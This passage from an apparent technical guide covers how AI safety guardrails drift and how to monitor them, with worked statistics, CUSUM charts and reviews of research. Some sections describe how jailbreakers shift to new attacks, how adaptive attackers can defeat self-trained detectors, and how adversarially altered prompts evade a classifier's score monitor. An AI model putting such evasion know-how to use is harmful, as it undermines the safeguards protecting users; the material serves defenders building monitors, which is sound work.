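Correct blocks have halved, while over-blocks have hardly changed because nearly all the traffic was harmless to begin with.

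A team that watched only precision might think the guardrail had got worse and switch to the lenient threshold. Precision would rise to 64%, but misses would rise from 250 to 750. At the prices assumed earlier, $40 for a miss and $1 for an over-block, the middle setting now costs about $20,000 a month and the lenient one would cost about $31,000, so the team should keep the middle setting.

The prevalence of violations rarely changes while everything else stays the same. If violations fall because the service bans a group of scammers, the remaining violations are a different mix, so recall may change too.

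### A new policy, or a new reading of the old one

Suppose the service removes its exemption for threats in fiction. Now 1,000 stories a month that the old policy permitted violate the new one, and the guardrail, which was trained on the old policy, blocks only 50 of them. Recall immediately falls from 90% to 76% (4,550 of 6,000), although the guardrail makes the same decisions as before.

Sandoval and Topcu point out that training fixes a classifier's implicit policy, which may differ from the policy of the company that deploys it. This mismatch can exist from the first day, so a team that first compares the two policies a year after launch may mistake it for drift.

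Companies often change the policy and the guardrail together, which makes live figures hard to interpret. For example, the 85% fall in blocks after Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology safeguards reflects both new rules and retraining.

Reviewers' standards can change even when the policy doesn't. New staff may read a clause differently, or a publicized incident may make everyone stricter. The guardrail's measured error rates then change although its true error rates stay the same.

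A change in prevalence can have this effect too, since people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the average student missed 51.1% of those images.

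Majority voting slightly increased the share of violations missed at 10% prevalence. Voting reduces errors when each person is right more than half the time, but increases them when each is usually wrong. If three people each miss 51.1% of violations independently, their majority vote misses 51.6%.

The researchers also ran a field experiment on a commercial platform for labelling medical images. For all workers, 20% of the images to be labelled showed cancerous cells, but some workers practised on feedback items with the same 20% rate and others on a balanced set. The balanced feedback reduced misses. Labelling policy violations requires different skills from labelling medical images, but the result supports the earlier advice that at least half of the known items in a reviewer's queue should be violations.

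In an audit, such a change in reviewers can look like an improvement in the guardrail. Suppose prevalence halves at the example service, and reviewers who used to notice 80% of the guardrail's misses now notice 60%. If they still label blocked items correctly, measured recall rises from 92% to 94%, even though true recall is still 90%.

### People trying to get past the guardrail

When a guardrail starts to block a jailbreak, some of the people who used that jailbreak look for another. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured how much this shift to new jailbreaks weakens a detector that is not updated. They call the shift concept drift, but they assume that a prompt's correct label never changes, so in the terms above it is a change in inputs.

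Their dataset contains 3,900 attack prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from WildChat. About 900 of the attacks come mainly from dated forum posts. The other 3,000 are partly simulated. For each day, the researchers drew ten attacks at random from 76 jailbreaks on a website where visitors voted for the ones that worked. Half the draws favoured jailbreaks with many votes, which a novice would find first, and half favoured those gaining votes fastest, which an experienced user might follow.

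The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter language model to detect attacks, using human labels from the first month, and then left it unchanged. It missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Over the whole test period it missed about 4%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

Weekly retraining cut the 4% to 0.3% at the same false positive rate, without any new human labels. Each week, the current detector labelled the new prompts. The researchers then trained its successor on all the data collected so far, treating those labels as correct. Retraining with human labels for every prompt did no better.

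This worked because the attacks changed slowly. In any week, most of them were similar enough to earlier attacks that the current detector recognized them and labelled them correctly, so the next detector could learn their new features. When the detector misses an attack, the attack enters the training data labelled as harmless, which trains the next detector to miss similar ones.

The method therefore needs a good initial detector and frequent updates. The table shows the share of attacks missed at a false positive rate of 0.3%.

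| Initial human labels | Retraining interval | Never retrained | Retrained on own labels | Retrained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week | Weekly | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| One week | Monthly | 4.5% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| One week | Every two months | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

Retraining the detector every two months on its own labels gave no benefit when it started with only a week of human labels. To save computing, the researchers also tried retraining it on only the half of the prompts it was least certain about. At a 1% false positive rate, that detector missed 2.2% of attacks, compared with 2.0% if it was never retrained and 0.2% if it was retrained on all the prompts.

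Sudden changes need a different method. Piet and colleagues tested the self-trained detector on two families of automatically generated attacks that don't resemble the human-written ones in its training data. It caught 10% of the attacks that produced harmful replies in one family and 14% in the other.

Their second method, active monitoring, which examines what a prompt does instead of how it looks, caught 51% and 79%. When the chat model gives a harmful reply, the system separates the suspected jailbreak from the original request and tries the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests. If the replies cover at least five categories of harm, the system flags the prompt as a general-purpose jailbreak.

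Active monitoring performed equally well throughout the ten months, but it was less accurate on familiar attacks. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 95.9% of those that produced harmful replies. Because of its false alarms, Piet and colleagues suggest using it to flag possible new attacks for human analysts, who can add examples to the detector's training data.

These results are weak evidence of how fast a guardrail's performance declines today. The data are three years old and cover only general-purpose jailbreaks that people wrote and that fit in a single message. Votes on a website determined the timing of about three-quarters of the attacks, and the same 76 jailbreaks recur throughout that part of the data, which makes retraining look more useful than it might be against constantly new ones. The researchers also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to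 it. An attacker who tests prompts against a guardrail could cause the kind of sudden change that defeats self-training.

The method would also be less reliable on traffic with a smaller share of attacks. Attacks make up 17% of the dataset, so with 99.7% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, only about 0.5% of the prompts the detector labels as attacks are harmless. If 0.5% of traffic were attacks, as with violations in the running example, the same error rates would make about 17% of those labels wrong. Training on those labels would lead the detector to repeat many of its over-blocks.

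For *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) collected 2.2 million real chatbot conversations and looked for trends in the timestamped ones from WildChat. Users' messages became neither more complex nor more toxic over time. The model's replies became less toxic in June 2023, which the researchers attribute to model updates. They conclude that attackers and defenders are not in an endlessly escalating arms race.

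This is compatible with the decay that Piet and colleagues found, because a new jailbreak doesn't have to be more complex than earlier ones to get past a detector that wasn't trained on it. Creo and colleagues also identified jailbreaks by toxic language, so they would have missed a politely worded request for dangerous help.

Operators rarely publish a guardrail's monthly miss rate, so more recent evidence from live systems is indirect. Anthropic's test of live blocking with Claude's self-assessment, described earlier, shows that attackers can adapt quickly when they see what triggers a block.

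### Updates to the surrounding system

A supplier may change a guardrail that a company is already using. OpenAI has told developers that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, so rules based on the model's scores may need recalibration. A threshold of 0.8 could block more or less content after an upgrade, even if the developer's code stayed the same.

New chat models can also come with new filters. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API safety filters* notes that a request blocked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 might succeed on the older Sonnet 4, which had different safety measures, and advises developers to retry blocked requests on Sonnet 4 automatically. For developers who did so, a change to either model's filters could alter the share of requests that still failed after the retry.

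An unchanged guardrail can perform differently when the chat model changes, because the new model writes different replies. For example, the recall of the filters around OpenAI's image generator depended on the generator's mode.

### Classifiers that read another model's internal vectors

Some guardrails depend on the chat model even more closely. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces vectors, lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Developers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognize vectors that tend to accompany violations. Probes need very little computing, but an update to the chat model changes the vectors it produces for the same text, and the probe was trained on the old ones.

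In March 2026, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues tested what such a change might do in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They used two small Qwen models to convert 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, into vectors. They trained a simple classifier on most of the vectors, then added artificial shifts of increasing size to the test vectors without changing the classifier.

The classifier's AUC, the probability that it scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one, started at 0.85 to 0.90. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Shifts below a nominal size of 1% lowered the AUC only slightly, but shifts above 2% lowered it to about 0.5.

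The classifier's average confidence fell only from 85% to 73% as it failed, and 72% of its errors came with a confidence above 80%. The classifier calculates confidence from a score's distance to the boundary, and random shifts push many scores to the wrong side without bringing them closer to it. A team that monitored average confidence could therefore overlook a complete failure.

The shifts are much larger than Sahoo and colleagues describe. Their formula adds separate noise to each of a vector's 896 numbers, so in a 2% shift the combined noise is about 0.6 times as long as the vector (0.02 × √896). This turns the vector by about 31°, rather than the roughly 1° they state. In another version of the test, they added the same small vector to every comment. That should move all the scores by nearly the same amount and leave the AUC almost unchanged, so the collapse they report is hard to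 explain. They acknowledge that their shifts may not represent real updates and that nobody knows how large the shifts in production are.

Real updates can turn vectors just as far without this damage. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four models and applied them unchanged to successors trained on a stronger model's answers. The vectors for individual prompts had turned by roughly 16° to 38°, but the AUC on XSTest changed by no more than about 0.01. This is probably because a real update moves similar texts in similar directions, whereas random noise moves each text separately and scrambles their order.

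Other updates lower performance more, though still far less than the simulation did. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes for four tasks on two models. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, lowered it that much in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Probes that detect personal data were affected most. Retraining a probe on the updated model typically recovered 98% of the loss, so the information was still in the vectors but was encoded differently.

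A guardrail can stop working as intended even if its AUC stays stable. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) examined 16 public model updates, two of them on two datasets. They set each probe's threshold to block 1% of harmless prompts, then kept the probe and threshold unchanged after the update. In 10 of the 18 tests, the false positive rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by more than half.

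In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC fell by less than 0.006. At that rate, the example service would wrongly block about 150,000 prompts a month instead of 10,000. In another case, recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, again with almost no change in the AUC. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order and the AUC stay the same, but many more harmless prompts cross a fixed threshold.

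These updates are real, but a chatbot company would not make all of them. Nine of the ten large increases came from the ten tests that started with a base model, which has not yet learned to follow instructions. A running service would rarely replace a base model with a chat model. In the other eight tests, one false positive rate more than doubled and one fell by more than half. The tests also differed in how the model received its prompts, so the starting model may not fully explain the difference.

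Version numbers were a poor guide to how much the false positive rate changed. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 multiplied the rate by about 3.2 for the base model and 2.3 for the chat model, while moving from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini raised it by only about 17%.

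## Detecting drift in a deployed guardrail

If a team relies on a quarterly audit, a sudden rise in misses or over-blocks can go unnoticed for three months. Daily automated statistics may reveal it sooner. Label-free monitors use only the traffic and the guardrail's output, so they cost little and can cover every exchange. However, the changes they detect, such as a shift in traffic, don't always mean more errors. Human labels show errors directly, but they arrive slowly and in small numbers.

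### Comparing new inputs with old ones

A team can compare this week's inputs with those from a reference period, such as the month of the last full audit. Software sorts both sets of text into the same categories, which can be topics or short sequences of characters, and calculates each category's share. The Jensen–Shannon distance measures how much the old shares P differ from the new shares Q:

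M = (P + Q) / 2

distance = √(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M))

The sums run over all the categories. The distance is 0 if the two sets of shares are identical and 1 if they have no category in common.

This catches broad changes, such as a new language or a wave of new users, but it is much less sensitive to a large change in a small part of the traffic. In the earlier nursing college example, harmless questions with an alarming word rose from 0.5% to 2% of permitted traffic, which raised the false positive rate to the service's limit. If the categories are "contains an alarming word" and "everything else", the distance between the old and new traffic is only 0.06.

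False alarms are also common. If students start asking about history during exam season, the distance rises, but the guardrail may still handle those questions well. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that such tests are independent of the model's performance and can therefore be too sensitive. They also can't detect a change in the policy or the guardrail, because neither alters what users type.

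### Scores and block rates

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the guardrail's recent scores with a reference set of scores. Let F(x) be the share of items that score x or lower. The KS statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a KS monitor on four safety classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of another kind, such as reworded harmful prompts or known jailbreaks. The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 tests. In 694 of them (87%), it raised no alarm before the change and none on a matching stream without a change. With a window of 100 items, it detected the change after about 40 items on average.

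The traffic in these tests switched abruptly from harmless to mostly harmful, which is much easier to detect than most real drift. When Leong simulated changed items arriving at a steady rate, the KS monitor detected them in at least 80% of trials only when they made up 20% or more of the stream.

The test's sensitivity is low because, by its formula, D can't exceed ε, the share of traffic that is new. With two windows of 100 items each, D will reach about 0.19 or more by chance in 5% of comparisons, so the test will usually miss a change in less than a fifth of the traffic. If violations at the example service doubled from 0.5% to 1%, D would be at most 0.005. Each window would need about 148,000 exchanges, more than four days' traffic, for a gap of that size to be statistically significant.

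The block rate is more sensitive to this change because it counts only items above the threshold. With prevalence π, recall R and false positive rate F,

block rate = πR + (1 − π)F

If violations doubled, the example service's block rate would rise from 1.4% to 1.9%, or from about 480 blocks a day to 630. Chance alone would rarely produce more than about 550. Real traffic also varies by day of the week, so the team should compare each day with the same day in earlier weeks. Separate rates for each language, customer and policy clause can reveal changes that don't show up in the total.

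The block rate barely changes when a guardrail misses a new type of harm. Suppose a new type of scam, which the guardrail always allows, replaces 5,000 harmless exchanges a month. Recall falls from 90% to 45%, but monthly blocks fall only from 14,450 to 14,400.

Monitoring the scores doesn't help if the new scams score like ordinary messages. In one of Leong's tests, the changed items were harmful prompts altered until a classifier scored them as safe. The KS monitor on that classifier's scores failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs. Llama Guard scored most of the same prompts as harmful, and a monitor on its scores raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs. Monitoring a second classifier can therefore reveal some harm that the first one allows, though this result is based on only 22 prompts.

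### Uncertainty and estimated accuracy

If the score p is the estimated probability of a violation, entropy measures how uncertain the classifier is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when p is 0.5 and about 0.08 when p is 0.01. A rise in average entropy means that more items have p near 0.5, perhaps because users have adopted new slang. Average entropy doesn't detect confident mistakes, which made up most of the mistakes in the simulation by Sahoo and colleagues.

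Average thresholded confidence turns confidence into an estimate of accuracy. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, describe the steps:

1. Run the classifier on labelled items from the reference period and find its error rate, say 50 errors in 1,000 items.
2. Choose a cut-off so that the same number of items, 50, have a confidence below it. They don't have to be the items the classifier got wrong.
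3. Apply this cut-off to unlabelled new traffic. If 80 of 1,000 new items fall below it, the estimated error rate is 8%.

The method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on a range of image and text datasets. It works when the classifier's confidence falls roughly in step with its accuracy. If the classifier confidently labels a new kind of harm as safe, the method counts that verdict as correct.

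Like accuracy itself, the estimate can also hide a rise in misses. If the example service's misses doubled, accuracy would fall only from 98.96% to 98.91%, so even a very good estimate might not show the change.

### Audits and a fixed set of items

Audits measure recall and precision on current traffic, so they can catch any kind of drift, including a change in policy, as long as reviewers apply the new rules correctly. But their estimates are imprecise. The example service's quarterly audit gave a recall interval of about 74% to 93%, so it might not detect a fall in recall from 90% to 80% between one quarter and the next.

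Rerunning a fixed set of labelled items detects changes in the guardrail itself more precisely. The set might contain 250 violating and 250 permitted items. Every night, software sends them through the live system and compares each verdict and score with the previous run. Since the items haven't changed, any difference comes from the system. Guardrails built on language models may vary from run to run, so the team should first run the set several times to learn how many verdicts normally change. Items close to the threshold are especially useful because their verdicts change first.

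After a model update like the worst one Shire and Kim examined, the guardrail would go overnight from blocking about 3 of the 250 permitted items to blocking 38. Sahoo and colleagues recommend checking classifiers against labelled data at every model update.

A fixed set can also reveal software faults. Some guardrails use reasoning models, which generate hidden reasoning before they answer. Leong found that with a limit of 16 output tokens, three reasoning models returned no valid score for any of 100 prompts, because their reasoning used up the limit. Software that replaces an empty reply with a default score may show no error. If that default is "safe", the next run of the fixed set will reveal the fault, because the guardrail will allow all 250 violating items.

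The fixed set can't detect changes in traffic. A guardrail can get every item right for a year while users move to topics the set doesn't cover. Stored replies also don't show how a new chat model writes, so a team with a reply filter should send a second set of requests to the chat model and have people label the new replies. As with any held-out test, developers must not tune the guardrail on the fixed set.

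### Adding up small changes with CUSUM

Any of these statistics varies from day to day, so the team needs a rule for when to act. SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a software guide, contrasts two common approaches. A Shewhart chart judges each sample alone, usually against a limit three standard deviations from the normal level. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence from all samples so far. To detect an increase, it updates a running total S after each sample:

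S = max(0, S + x − baseline − k)

Here x is the latest value, and k is an allowance that keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. Teams often set k to half the increase they want to detect. The total never goes below zero, so a long run of low values doesn't delay the response to a later increase.

Suppose an LLM judge checks 1,000 random exchanges a day and normally disagrees with the guardrail on 2.0% of them. The team sets k at 0.5 percentage points and the alarm threshold at 3 points. If the true rate rises to 3.0%, S grows by 0.5 points a day on average and triggers an alarm on about day six. The daily rates below are invented.

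| Day | Disagreement rate | Rate − 2.0 − 0.5 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | +0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 2.7% | +0.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3.1% | +0.6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3.3% | +0.8 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 2.6% | +0.1 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 3.1% | +0.6 | 3.0 (alarm) |

The standard deviation of a daily rate based on 1,000 items is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or 0.44 points, so the three-standard-deviation limit is 3.33%. None of the six daily rates exceeds it. If the true rate were 3.0%, the daily rate would still fall below the limit on about three days in four.

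Over six days, though, the daily limit has about an 83% chance of triggering an alarm at least once, so CUSUM isn't faster with these settings. But CUSUM would cause less than one false alarm in a thousand years, compared with one about every 410 days for the daily limit. If the team lowered the CUSUM alarm threshold to 1 point, it would get about one false alarm a year and detect the rise in about three days on average, compared with four for the daily limit.

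CUSUM has a larger advantage when the change is small. If the true rate rose to only 2.5%, the daily limit would take about three weeks on average to trigger an alarm. With k at 0.25 points and the alarm threshold at 1.8, CUSUM would take about eight days, with a similar rate of false alarms.

The same rule works for audits. If the example service spreads its quarterly sample of 2,000 high-scoring passed items evenly, it labels 154 a week and normally finds about three misses. With k at 1.4 misses and the alarm at 5, CUSUM would detect a doubling of misses in about four weeks and raise a false alarm roughly every three years. CUSUM wouldn't detect an increase confined to low-scoring traffic, where reviewers rarely find any misses.

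Medical AI has a similar monitoring problem. *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis Using CUSUM* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) applies CUSUM to models used in clinical care. A tool that Prathapan presented for the US Food and Drug Administration calculates the CUSUM settings from an acceptable false-alarm rate and estimates how long it will take to detect drift.

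### False alarms and repeated looks

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate is suitable for a single look at the data, but a team that runs it every day should expect about 18 false alarms a year. Each one takes time to investigate, and people soon learn to ignore a monitor whose alarms are usually false.

Each added monitor increases the chance of a false alarm. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives the false-alarm rate of a standard three-standard-deviation chart as one in 370 observations. Ten independent charts that each get a new value daily would therefore produce a false alarm about every five weeks. To keep the overall rate at α across m monitors, the team can use α/m for each one (the Bonferroni correction). For seven monitors and an overall rate of 1% a week, each could have a weekly rate of about 0.14%. These stricter thresholds slow detection, so a few monitors that target likely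 failures are better than dozens chosen because they are easy to compute.

A false-alarm rate is hard to interpret without a time span. In Leong's tests, between 2% and 9.5% of streams of 500 unchanged prompts triggered a false alarm, depending on the classifier. The example service handles 67 times that many exchanges a day, so at the same rates it would get between one and six false alarms daily.

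Those tests also used fairly uniform harmless prompts. On a more realistic mixture that included creative writing and code, the KS monitor's false-alarm rate on one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the alarm limit on representative traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%. CUSUM raised false alarms on every stream in one run on the mixture, but its false-alarm rate hardly changed in another, and Leong couldn't reconcile the two results.

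Sequential tests let a team check the data as often as it likes. One kind works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose the normal error rate is 2%, and the team wants to detect a rise to 3%. It starts with an imaginary $1. Each error multiplies the stake by 3/2, and each correct verdict multiplies it by 97/98. If the true error rate is still 2%, the expected stake remains $1, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, by Ville's inequality. The team can therefore check after every item and raise an alarm at $20. If the error rate is 3% from the start, this takes about 1,350 items on average.

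The guarantee can delay detection, because the stake usually shrinks while the guardrail performs normally. At 1,000 items a day, a month without drift shrinks it so much that a later rise to 3% would take about four more weeks to trigger the alarm. CUSUM avoids this delay by never letting its total fall below zero, but it is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

The guarantee also assumes the team knows the normal rate. A betting test's false-alarm rate was 1.0% to 4.5% when Leong estimated a classifier's normal average score from 500 items, and 0.0% to 0.8% when the average was known.

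Podkopaev and Ramdas used related methods in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) to monitor errors on labelled data. Their test raises an alarm only when there is strong evidence that the error rate exceeds its original level by more than a chosen tolerance. Changes in traffic that don't cause more errors therefore don't trigger it.

### DriftGuard

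Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, combined several kinds of monitor for a classifier that detects toxic comments. They used five families:

- Text drift is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the character sequences in old and new comments.
- Identity harm covers the share of comments labelled as attacks on an identity group and the average identity-attack score.
- Uncertainty is the change in average entropy.
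- Toxic risk covers the average predicted probability of toxicity and the share of comments predicted to be toxic.
- Missed toxicity is the change in the share of all comments that are toxic but predicted to be harmless.

If any monitor exceeds its limit, the system updates the classifier. The first experiment used Civil Comments, a collection of comments on news sites. The researchers trained the classifier on earlier comments and tested it on 6,500 from 2017. For the second, they trained a classifier on another dataset, Jigsaw, and tested it on 3,000 entries from DynaHate.

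| Monitor | Uses labels | Limit | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text drift | No | 0.30 | 0.0775 | 0.2796 |
| Identity-attack rate | Yes | 0.005 | +0.0325 (alarm) | Not available |
| Identity-attack score | Yes | 0.01 | +0.0313 (alarm) | Not available |
| Entropy | No | 0.03 | +0.0065 | +0.2188 (alarm) |
| Average toxic probability | No | 0.03 | −0.0007 | +0.1409 (alarm) |
| Share predicted toxic | No | Not given | −0.0011 | +0.1653 (alarm) |
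| Missed toxicity | Yes | 0.005 | +0.0123 (alarm) | +0.1311 (alarm) |

On Civil Comments, text drift stayed far below its limit while identity attacks and missed toxicity increased. Xin and colleagues conclude that text drift alone can overlook changes that matter for safety. The table supports the stronger conclusion that only monitors using labels raised an alarm on this dataset. The missed-toxicity monitor used the true labels, which a live service wouldn't have right away. Xin and colleagues suggest delayed reviews or disagreement between models as substitutes, but didn't test either.

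The results on DynaHate give label-free monitoring more support, since entropy and both measures of toxic risk rose sharply. But the change was extreme, from ordinary comments to entries designed to fool a classifier, and the study doesn't report how often the monitors raise false alarms on unchanged traffic.

A live guardrail would need different limits. At the example service, misses make up 0.05% of all exchanges. Even if the guardrail began to miss every violation, that share would rise only to 0.5%. The missed-toxicity monitor would never raise an alert, because the increase of 0.45 percentage points is below its limit of 0.5 points.

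After an alarm, DriftGuard retrains a small part of the classifier on 800 selected comments. Up to 35% are toxic comments the classifier is likely to miss, 25% are likely misses that involve identity groups, 25% are harmless comments it is likely to flag, and 15% are uncertain cases. Choosing most of these comments also requires labels. The researchers compared this update with no update and with an update on 800 random comments, half of them toxic.

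The last two columns below are calculated from the published averages over three runs. Dividing the missed share by 1 − recall gives the toxic share of the test data, and the reported accuracy then determines the false positive rate.

| Test and update | Recall | Missed toxic comments, share of all | Implied toxic share | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, none | 84.5% | 7.7% | 50% | 22% |
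| Civil Comments, random | 85.0% | 5.0% | 33% | 19% |
| Civil Comments, selected | 87.8% | 6.1% | 50% | 21% |
| DynaHate, none | 71.1% | 15.9% | 55% | 63% |
| DynaHate, random | 81.7% | 7.9% | 43% | 59% |
| DynaHate, selected | 85.2% | 8.1% | 55% | 71% |

The random updates' accuracy and share of missed comments can't be compared with those of the other updates, because their rows imply test data with fewer toxic comments. Although their listed share of missed comments is the smallest, with the same toxic share as in the other rows they would have missed about 7.5% on Civil Comments and 10.1% on DynaHate, more than the selected updates did.

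On Civil Comments, the selected update raised recall by about three points without flagging more harmless comments. On DynaHate, it raised recall by 14 points, but the false positive rate rose from about 63% to 71%. Part of that trade-off probably comes from the threshold. The researchers set the original classifier's threshold on old data but set the updated classifiers' thresholds on new data, aiming for 85% recall. A fairer comparison would also have reset the original classifier's threshold on the new data, which alone might have produced much of the gain in recall.

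### Can label-free monitors replace audits?

Label-free monitoring is cheaper and faster than an audit, which takes hundreds of hours, and it can be used where reviewers can't read customers' traffic. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) argue that a second model can learn where the first one tends to fail. They train this error estimator on labelled reference data, then choose a cut-off for its estimates above which most items have large errors. In production, the system raises an alarm when clearly more items than before exceed it.

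The error estimator doesn't have to be very accurate. In tests on data such as house prices and credit applications, estimators that explained less than 30% of the variation in errors still identified 40% to 90% of the items with large errors. Usually, fewer than a quarter of the flagged items were false alarms.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, detect drift by sampling many slightly different versions of a classifier's final layer, all consistent with its training data. Their method raises an alarm when the largest disagreement between one of these versions and the original is unusually high. They proved that, under certain assumptions about the change, the method detects harmful drift and ignores harmless drift. They also tested it on images and medical data.

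Garg and colleagues proved that, without restrictions on the classifier, accuracy on new traffic can be inferred from old labelled data and new unlabelled data only if assumptions about how the data has changed fully determine P(y | x), the probability that a given item violates the policy. Different assumptions can give very different accuracy estimates for the same traffic.

Suppose a guardrail blocks every message with a payment link and allows everything else, and the share of messages with payment links rises from 10% to 15%. Without labels, the team can see this increase but can't tell which of the last two columns applies.

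| Per 1,000 messages | Before | After, if only the inputs changed | After, if only prevalence changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a link | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Violations among them (blocked) | 20 | 30 | 77 |
| Other messages | 900 | 850 | 850 |
| Violations among them (missed) | 10 | 9 | 39 |

If users send more links but each kind of message is as likely to be a violation as before, misses fall slightly. If scammers have become more common but write the same mix of messages as before, misses almost quadruple. When both can change at once, the unlabelled traffic is consistent with other outcomes too. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a related impossibility result for guarantees that must hold separately for each class. For a guardrail, that would mean separate guarantees for violating and permitted items, as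 recall and the false positive rate require.

The disagreement is therefore about whether the assumptions are realistic for guardrails. They often are for harmless traffic. If more nurses join the service, the verdict on each medical question stays the same, and the team can estimate the new false positive rate from the old rate for each type of question. The assumptions are much weaker for new kinds of harm. An error estimator trained on old mistakes has no examples of a new coded threat, and all the versions of a classifier may agree that the threat is harmless. A policy change is even harder to detect. When the service in the earlier example removed its exemption for fiction, recall fell, but the inputs, scores and blocks stayed the same.

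The evidence favours using label-free monitors to decide when and where to audit, and labels to measure the errors. Sandoval and Topcu's method does this by running labelled audits after an alarm. A team should also keep auditing when there is no alarm, because the most dangerous drift may not trigger one.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many from a model. It applies prediction-powered inference, the correction for LLM judges described earlier, to a sequential test. At each step, the monitor receives one true label and 15 unlabelled items, which another model labels. Because the true labels correct that model's bias, the limit on false alarms holds even if the model is poor.

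In a test with gradually worsening images, the error rate crossed the acceptable limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and a labels-only monitor at about step 800, but a label-free monitor never raised one. When a question-answering language model began to receive harder questions, its error rate crossed the limit at step 280, and the two monitors that used labels raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530. More accurate labelling models shortened the delay. With fixed settings, the average alarm came at step 528 with the weakest model and step 461 with GPT-4.1.

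The saving over labels alone is modest, and both monitors were slow, partly because they track the average error since monitoring began. If a guardrail's error rate is 2% for 300 days and then doubles, the average won't exceed 2.5% for another 100 days, even with perfect labels. A team that uses this kind of test should restart it regularly, for example after each quarterly audit, and allow for the restarts when it sets the false-alarm rate.

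## What to do after an alarm

An alarm shows that a monitored statistic has changed, but the guardrail may be working as well as before. A team that retrains it immediately could spend a week on what was really a logging fault. It is safer to take these steps in order:

1. Check for a fault in the data or software.
2. Audit a fresh sample of current traffic.
3. Identify the error types behind the change.
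4. Choose a repair.
5. Test the repair at the release gate.
6. Release it, with the old version ready to return.
7. Reset the monitor's baseline.

Suppose the new scam from the previous section reaches the example service. It makes up 0.5% of traffic, or about 164 exchanges a day, and the guardrail allows all of them. An LLM judge that checks 1,000 random exchanges a day flags the scams in its sample, so its rate of disagreement with the guardrail rises from 2.0% to 2.5%. The CUSUM chart raises an alarm after about eight days, when roughly 1,300 scams have got through.

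### Finding the cause

The team can start by checking the fixed set of labelled items that it reruns every night. If the guardrail's verdicts on those items have changed, the cause is something in the system, such as a new model version or a software fault. The team should also have the judge relabel the same items, because an update to the judge would change the disagreement rate too. It should then check that the logs are complete.

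A fresh audit narrows down the remaining causes:

| Guardrail's verdicts on the fixed set | Fresh audit | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | More errors | An update or a fault in the guardrail |
| Unchanged | More errors | New kinds of traffic or a new policy |
| Unchanged | More errors, but reviewers also label old items differently | A change in reviewers' standards |
| Unchanged | No more errors than before | A harmless change in traffic or a false alarm |

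The audit should cover only the traffic since the change began, because a sample from the whole quarter would dilute the new errors. The last day on which the CUSUM chart's total was zero gives a rough starting date. The audit must also exclude any items used to train or tune the guardrail.

Reading the exchanges on which the judge and guardrail disagreed first is a quick way to find the new error type. Over the eight days, the judge checked 8,000 exchanges and disagreed with the guardrail on about 200. One reviewer can read those in 17 hours and will find about 40 scams. Reading a random sample of 4,000 passed exchanges would take 333 hours and turn up about 20 scams. The team still needs to sample the exchanges on which the judge and guardrail agreed, since both may be missing another type of error.

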